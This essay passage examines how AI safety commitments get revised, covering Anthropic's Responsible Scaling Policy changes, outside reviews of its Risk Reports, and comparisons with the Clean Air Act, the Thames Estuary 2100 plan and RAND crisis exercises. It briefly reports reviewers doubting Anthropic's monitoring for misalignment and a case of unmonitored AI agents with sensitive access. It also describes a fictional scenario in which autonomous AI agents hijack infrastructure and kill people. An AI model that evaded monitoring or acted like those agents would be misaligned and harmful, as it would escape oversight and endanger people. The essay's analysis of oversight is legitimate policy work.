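OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 commits the company to reviewing it at least once a year. Google DeepMind published versions of its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. In the first version, the company aimed to test models for dangerous capabilities after every sixfold increase in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as extra computing, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the February 2025 version, it promised to publish substantive revisions but gave no date for them.

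Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the dangers of its models and whether the benefits justify them. If the company decides that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. About once a year, an outside party checks whether Anthropic followed its procedures. The policy itself has no review date. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the directors.

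Anthropic published five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so it doesn't seem to need a set date to make it revise. On 2 December it still listed the July version, 3.4, as the latest. The greater danger with so many revisions is that outsiders lose track of what the company has promised.

The legal duties may not help much with this. Anthropic meets the requirements of laws such as SB 53 through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, so the duty to justify changes seems to apply to that document and not to the more ambitious voluntary policy. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, calls the compliance framework weaker and says it has no binding provisions on internal use of models.

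### How Anthropic's policy changed

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, and to test for dangerous capabilities every three months. A year later it reviewed its own compliance and reported that it had finished its latest tests three days late and had left out some standard techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. In October 2024 it extended the interval between tests to six months, explaining that the shorter one had led to rushed work.

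That explanation is plausible, because a hurried test can miss a dangerous ability. The new version also called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, so they would happen sooner if development sped up. But a company that relaxes a deadline just after missing it needs to give outsiders evidence beyond its own account.

Two changes in 2025 made the policy easier to satisfy. In March, Anthropic dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had models at the level below, calling the requirement unnecessarily complex. In May, it narrowed its stricter security standard, ASL-3, so that it no longer required stopping sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. Anthropic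 may be right, but it lowered the standard in the same month it first had to meet it.

The largest change came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version separates the company's own plans, which don't depend on what its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry. The old policy promised adequate safeguards regardless of what other companies did, but Anthropic now says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development if it is clearly in the lead with a model capable of automating AI research, or if every rival with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched.

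Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the American government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. A RAND report had found that security against the most capable governments was not currently possible and would probably need help from national security agencies.

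Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, similarly prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. Its analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, says the overall effect depends on how Anthropic carries out the changes and how other companies react. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Calvin's main complaint is that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei replied that the policy needed the flexibility.

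Anthropic's reasons explain why the old promise had become hard to keep, but they do not excuse how it was written. By its own account, Anthropic recognised in 2023 that it probably could not provide some of the later safeguards alone, and hoped that governments would be helping by then. It had identified a load-bearing, vulnerable assumption but published no hedge. If it had said in 2023 what it would do without their help, people who relied on the promise would have known its limits, and the 2026 revision would have been much easier to judge.

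Anthropic has kept some of its new promises. It planned to build an automated system that would find ways around its safeguards at least as well as the outside researchers it rewards for doing so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic calls such goals public targets rather than hard commitments, and it grades its own progress on them. It has also said it will try not to lower a goal simply because it failed to meet it.

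### A threshold that moved before Anthropic met it

The policy's threshold for automated research shows how hard it can be to judge a revision. A company meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include the automation of research. Anthropic clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again on 8 July. The July version makes clear that the threshold is not met if AI is only keeping progress steady, even if progress would otherwise have slowed sharply. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of rapid self-improvement and had found this difficult to define.

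Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the threshold since the previous report and assesses the company's models as of 15 July, when the new definition was a week old. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July.

The July revision may not have affected the result, although its timing looks bad. The new definition excludes cases where progress is steady or slowing, and progress at Anthropic was speeding up. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from the private version that the report's figures implied 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had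 not yet been crossed. Anthropic could have settled the question by publishing its assessment under both the old and new definitions.

On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, and did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met it. The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. That is sensible, since the research behind faster progress is already over by the time a benchmark shows it. But Zinner points out that outsiders have too little of the forecasting evidence to check the decision. Zinner also found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

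The rewrite changed what Anthropic has to do if AI development accelerates dramatically. The 2025 policy also had a threshold for this, though defined differently, and Anthropic would have had to put the required safeguards in place or stop training and deploying the models concerned. Under the 2026 policy, it has to carry out its own plans, such as ambitious security research and keeping records of all critical AI development, while the stronger measures remain recommendations for the industry. Anthropic said it was still evaluating what meeting the threshold implied.

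Less than three weeks later, on 30 November, Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The policy did not clearly require this, so critics who expected Anthropic never to slow down without a binding promise were too pessimistic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, describes its recent voluntary actions as first steps that he hopes to formalise over time. Until he does, outsiders can hold the company to less than they could with a written trigger.

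### What outside reviewers found

METR has reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports three times in 2026. The first review concerned the February report, which argued that the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one in May, with an appendix on the differences, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report.

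The October review covered the risk that misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its developers did not intend, could do serious harm inside the company. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

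If the risk is low mainly because the models can't yet do much harm, each more capable model weakens that conclusion, and nobody should still be relying on July's assessment a year later. A reviewer could state which new ability would make the conclusion out of date.

The October review was also fairly limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or stop them from publishing it. It did neither, and they report making only minor changes in response to its comments. METR had much more access for its November assessment, but Anthropic's redactions kept most of the best evidence out of the published version. More access can therefore improve a reviewer's judgement without letting the public check much more.

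Anthropic's current policy automatically requires a full outside review if a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold and the report has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic met the threshold based on its expectations of future models, so it isn't clear that the next report will cover a model that crosses it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review of all or part of any report, though that review may be private. The Trust must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. In a public review, they can publish criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

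The reports have also partly won over one critic, Mowshowitz, who says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to doubt them. He discusses problems from the August report, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources.

### Planned revision in older American rules

Regulators had to plan under deep uncertainty long before AI. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation*, McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010) surveyed American health, safety and environmental rules for what they call planned adaptation, where regulators commit in advance to re-examining a rule and make a systematic effort to gather the evidence they will need. They found few examples. Many laws mention future review, but a review can do little if nobody has funded new research by the time it starts.

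The Clean Air Act, one of the best examples of scheduled revision in law, requires the Environmental Protection Agency to review its limits on common pollutants every five years, with advice from an independent scientific committee. The agency also funds research on the pollutants' health effects. It has often missed the deadline. It set a new standard for airborne particles in 1987 but did not finish the next review until 1997, after a lawsuit by the American Lung Association forced it to act.

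The deadline was useful even though the agency missed it by five years, because it let outsiders sue. A company's voluntary policy usually does not. The agency has also revised its limits in both directions, relaxing its ozone standard from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million in 1979 and tightening it several times since. A regulator with that record is easier to believe when it says new evidence supports a looser rule.

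### Telling learning from backsliding

Four tests help distinguish a revision based on new evidence from one that merely avoids a burden. They are whether the organisation said in advance what would justify the change, whether it published the change with its reasons, whether someone independent examined it, and whether revisions sometimes make the commitment stricter. The table applies these tests to four of the revisions above.

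| Revision | Reason stated in advance? | Published? | Independent check? | Anything stricter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delays high-risk duties, 2026 | No: the original dates did not depend on standards being ready | Yes | Yes: Parliament and the Council had to agree | Yes: a new ban |
| Anthropic doubles its testing interval, 2024 | No: it followed a missed deadline | Yes | None published | Yes: a new threshold for AI research |
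| Anthropic rewrites its policy, February 2026 | Partly: it had foreseen the difficulty but not said what it would do | Yes | Only afterwards | Yes: Risk Reports and some outside review |
| Anthropic revises its research threshold, July 2026 | No | Yes | Only afterwards | Yes: it has to disclose redactions |

All four revisions were published, which is the easiest test to pass, but none fully passes the first test, that the reason for the change was written down in advance. That test is the most informative because it is hard to invent a convenient reason before anyone knows how difficult a commitment will be to keep. An organisation can prepare for it by recording, beside each commitment, one finding that would justify loosening it and one that would require tightening it.

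The last test is the easiest to game. A company could add reporting duties every time it drops a promise to stop, and its list of changes would look balanced. Outsiders should compare changes of the same kind and check whether the organisation has ever tightened a limit that was already a burden to it. Anthropic's pause in November is the closest example, but it was a decision about releases, not a revision of the policy. It would count for more if Anthropic wrote the reasons for the pause into the policy, so that the same evidence would require another one.

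## What experiments and long-running plans show about these methods

The EU, Anthropic and the Environmental Protection Agency all revised their rules, but that doesn't show that they ended up with better ones. To find out whether planning methods help, researchers would ideally take many similar organisations, choose half at random to list assumptions, set triggers and replan on a schedule, and compare the two halves ten years later. Nobody seems to have done this. The evidence that exists comes from weaker designs:

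| Evidence | What it can show | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiments | Whether a method changes people's choices | Whether those choices work out better in a real organisation |
| Comparisons of organisations | Whether organisations that plan more perform better | Whether planning is the reason |
| Plans that have reached their review dates | Whether people carry out the reviews and act on them | What would have happened without the plan |
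| Crisis exercises | What a group finds it lacks | Whether having it would help |

### Scenarios against forecasts

Supporters of robust planning expect people to choose more robust plans when they see several possible futures instead of a forecast. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) examined this by asking people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery, given several objectives and much uncertainty about its future. All the participants used a tool that encouraged them to explore a large and varied set of options, but some saw the uncertainty as scenarios and others as forecasts.

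Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a strategy that performed well across the full range of uncertainties. Gong and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the scenario group paying more attention to worst-case futures.

This is good evidence that the way analysts present uncertainty affects what people choose. It would be stronger if an independent team repeated the study, since Lempert helped to develop Robust Decision Making. The study also doesn't show whether the robust choice was the better one. For example, seeing scenarios might lead the AI safety institute's board to switch from Build to Split. On the institute's illustrative payoffs, that switch would lose 1.4 if the correct probability of early arrival was 20% and gain 1.8 if it was 60%.

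Experiments on the premortem have a similar limitation. They provide stronger evidence that imagining failure lowers confidence than that it improves results. Researchers have studied Robust Decision Making in a few other laboratory experiments and in workshops with water managers, but its developers say it needs much more evaluation.

### Organisations that plan

Far more researchers have asked whether organisations that plan perform better. *Does Strategic Planning Improve Organizational Performance?* (George, Walker and Monster, 2019) combined 87 correlations from 31 studies of companies and public bodies, with an average of 278 organisations per study. The pooled correlation between planning and performance was 0.23, with a 95% interval of 0.19 to 0.27. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation that planning and performance have in common, which is only about 5%.

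The results also varied widely between studies. The spread George and colleagues report implies that the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.5. Planning was most strongly linked to effectiveness, meaning whether an organisation achieved its goals, and most weakly to efficiency.

Most of the studies measured both planning and results from the same source, usually a survey. A manager who feels good about the organisation may rate both too highly. In the analysis, the predicted correlation between formal planning and effectiveness in American companies is about 0.42 when both measures come from one source and 0.25 when they come from several. Journals may also have favoured positive results. One of two statistical tests for this bias detected it.

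Better measurement would still not show that planning causes success. Successful organisations can afford more planners, and good managers may both plan carefully and run things well for other reasons. Suppose, for illustration, that planning has no effect at all, but that the quality of management has a correlation of 0.5 with planning and 0.5 with performance. If nothing else connects the two, their correlation will be

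0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25

That is slightly more than the pooled result. George and colleagues conclude that strategic planning should be a standard part of management, but these correlations can't support such a strong recommendation.

A later study with much more data, *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2022), used 183 independent samples, 84 of them new to this kind of analysis, and corrected for measurement error. TU Dresden's summary for managers, *Does corporate planning pay off?* (2023), reports that planning correlates with performance, that the effect size has been stable over time, and that manufacturers benefit more than other firms. It also says that planning is still worthwhile in turbulent times. But the extra samples only make the estimate of the correlation more precise, and don't show what causes it. Researchers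 also disagree about whether the findings are consistent, and *Over Half a Century of Strategic Planning Performance Research* describes them as mixed and often counterintuitive.

These studies also measure something much broader than planning under deep uncertainty. Formal planning here means analysing the organisation and its surroundings, setting goals and writing plans, which an organisation could do without setting any triggers or review dates. The nearest result is for comprehensive planning, in which planners compare many options before choosing. It was linked to performance almost as strongly as formal planning was. George and colleagues call for more research on how easily plans can change. They also found no studies of plans shared by several organisations, a serious gap for anyone whose AI plan depends on companies and governments acting together.

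### The Thames plan after ten years

Some plans that use these methods have already reached their review dates. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published the Thames Estuary 2100 plan with its partners in 2012. The plan covers flood protection for London and the estuary until the end of the century and uses adaptation pathways, which map in advance what can follow each action. The agency checks the estuary every five years and revises the plan every ten, as it explains in *Taking an adaptive approach*.

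For the first full revision, the agency examined ten indicators, including sea level, river flows, the condition of flood defences, closures of the Thames Barrier, habitat and attitudes to flood risk. The Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) sets out the results. The reviewers keep the heights that the defences have to reach and change only the dates. The agency lists what moved in *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*:

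| Step | Date in the 2012 plan | Date after the review |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences downstream of the Barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Upgrade defences upstream of the Barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide how to replace or upgrade the Barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the replacement or upgrade working | 2070 | 2070 |

At Southend, near the mouth of the estuary, the sea rose by about 3.6 millimetres a year between 1990 and 2018, close to the rate in the original plan. The agency brought the upstream deadline forward by 15 years mainly because climate scientists had published new projections. It adopted the highest of the main British projections, a rise of 1.15 metres between 1990 and 2100, because a mistake could be disastrous for London.

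The tide gauges cannot yet confirm that projection. At 3.6 millimetres a year, the sea rose about 10 centimetres in the first 28 years. To reach 1.15 metres by 2100, it would have to rise another 105 centimetres in 82 years, or nearly 13 millimetres a year, which is about three and a half times the recent rate.

Tracking closures of the Barrier would not have warned planners either. The agency wants no more than 50 closures a year on average to keep the Barrier reliable, and higher walls upstream allow it to close the Barrier less often. By 2020 closures had not increased by a statistically significant amount, although there were 50 in the stormy winter of 2013–14. Planners who relied only on sea level and closures would have kept the 2065 deadline. They therefore need to watch for new forecasts and better methods as well as new measurements.

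The agency also raised its estimates of how long the work would take, but kept the same deadlines for finishing it. It now allows 10 to 15 years to plan the downstream upgrades instead of five, so planning has to begin between 2025 and 2030, rather than in 2035, to meet the 2040 deadline. For the Barrier, it allows 30 years between the decision and the finished work instead of 20, so the decision has to be made 10 years earlier.

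The review also showed that the share of existing defences in the required condition had fallen from 98.6% to 97.5% in five years, just below the 98% target. The agency suspected that they were deteriorating faster than it had assumed. In *Funding Thames Estuary 2100*, the agency estimates that the plan will cost about £16.2 billion from 2023 to 2100. The estimate has risen by around 50% since 2012, partly because of inflation and partly because of this faster deterioration.

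The agency can find a problem without having the power to fix it. It maintains only 12% of the fixed defences, or 39% by length, and outside the London area it has no express power to make other owners repair theirs. The plan's advisers asked the government for long-term funding and for legal force in local planning, according to UK Climate Risk's *TE2100 Advisory Group*. An AI plan can have the same weakness if its reviewers can revise the plan but don't control the budget or the companies that have to act on it.

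The reviews ran somewhat late. The Environment Agency planned to publish the revised plan in 2022 but published it in April 2023. Monitoring for the 15-year review was planned for 2025, and the agency published a summary in August 2026, according to its *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100)* (2023). These delays matter little because the next major deadline is in 2040.

The Thames plan is good evidence that an organisation can keep a review schedule for more than a decade and change expensive commitments as a result. It is much weaker evidence that adaptation pathways produce better decisions, because we can't compare it with an ordinary plan for the same river, which might also have changed after the new climate projections. The largest decision, what to do about the Barrier, has not yet been made.

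The Dutch Delta Programme received similar news, kept its schedule and commissioned more research. It may take decades of observing the sea to learn whether the Dutch or the British response was better.

### Why AI is harder to monitor than the sea

Flood planners agree on how to measure sea level, even though they disagree about how fast it will rise, and the sea-level record at Southend goes back to 1911. AI planners have no agreed measure of progress, since benchmarks and AI companies' own research data give very different estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete.

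AI also changes much faster than the agency can review its plan. The agency published its monitoring results in February 2021 and the revised plan 26 months later. In that time, the sea would rise by about 8 millimetres at 3.6 millimetres a year, while the length of task AI can complete would grow about 150-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months. An AI institute that copied the Thames timetable would publish a plan based on outdated information about AI.

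Unlike the sea, AI companies can also respond to the plan. A company that knows a test will trigger an expensive duty may train its models for the test or argue about what the result means. Flood engineers can calculate how high a wall must be to keep out a given tide, but nobody can calculate with similar confidence how strong a safeguard must be to contain a given AI system. An AI review may therefore have to change the required safeguards as well as the dates.

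People planning for AI can still copy some of the Thames plan's structure. They can re-estimate lead times at every review and give each job to a named body, as the agency does in *What needs to be done across the estuary*. For example, councils must produce visions for their riversides by 2030, and the owners of upstream defences must finish upgrading them by 2050.

### Rehearsing an AI crisis

No AI plan is old enough to have a record like the Thames plan's, but researchers can put people in an imagined crisis and see what they are missing. RAND's Day After AGI exercises do this with current and former officials, researchers and people from industry. Girven, who works on the series, reported in October 2025 that RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours. Each session lasts two hours, so the average was about 13 players.

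Players usually act as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They face a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. They discuss the crisis, recommend a response, then learn of an unexpected development and discuss it again. Notetakers record the judgements the players struggle with, the capabilities they want, and the plans they wish someone had already written.

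*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions about a fictional cyberattack that takes over vehicles, drones and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, the players learn that AI agents acting on their own are responsible and are spreading around the world. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 researchers.

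In the first half, the players did not know who had launched the attack, and the responses they favoured for different attackers were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for military action around Taiwan if it was China, but wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks if it was an uncontrolled AI. Some steps seemed useful in either case, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might have taken over.

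All four groups wanted to shut down the affected machines, but doubted that the government could shut them down selectively or knew which infrastructure to disconnect first. They also wanted a faster way to analyse AI systems, backups for essential services and a private channel to China for this kind of emergency. Players in one session pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so the government would need a secure alternative before it could coordinate a response.

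*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions on another scenario, in which players learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and then that an American company claimed to have built it already. Players wanted a way to check such claims and an established way for the government to work with AI companies. Those who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage recommended more aggressive action, while those more worried about safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Written American AI strategies differ over the same assumptions, and the simulated crisis did not resolve the disagreement.

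The largest published set of exercises concerns a virus designed with AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases the virus and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning, but also wanted more intelligence work and better monitoring of who was acquiring the technology. Their recommendations depended on whether they thought AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it, and whether they preferred restricting AI models or pursuing the people misusing them.

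RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) combines observations from five of the exercises with interviews and published research to study how businesses and civil society could reduce the risks of AI, in some cases by making up for gaps in government action.

Officials can check some of the gaps without another exercise, such as whether the government has a tested way to shut down a fleet of hijacked vehicles. Different groups also asked for many of the same things, which is encouraging, but they were all responding to the same script. The list of missing capabilities therefore depends heavily on which crises RAND chose. The cyberattack scenario hid the attacker's identity, so players were bound to want better ways to identify attackers, and players facing a pandemic would naturally want better disease surveillance.

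The exercises also don't measure whether planning works, because no comparison group started with a plan and there was no agreed score for how well a group handled the crisis. A group that asked for a secure communications system might have made the same mistakes with one. Smith and colleagues intend to investigate this by rerunning the scenario with some of the missing capabilities supplied, and by asking players to criticise plans written in advance.

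RAND could turn those later runs into a proper experiment. It could choose at random which groups receive a prepared plan, then ask judges who don't know which groups had one to score the decisions. The session would be the unit to count, because people in the same room influence one another. With n sessions in each half of the experiment, the smallest effect that researchers would have about an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

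2.8 × √(2 ÷ n) standard deviations

If RAND had used one scenario for all 52 sessions and divided them evenly into two groups, it could have detected an effect as small as about 0.8 standard deviations, which is still large. With ten sessions, it could have detected only an effect of at least 1.8 standard deviations. RAND would therefore learn more about whether planning helps by repeating one short crisis many times than by running many different crises a few times each.
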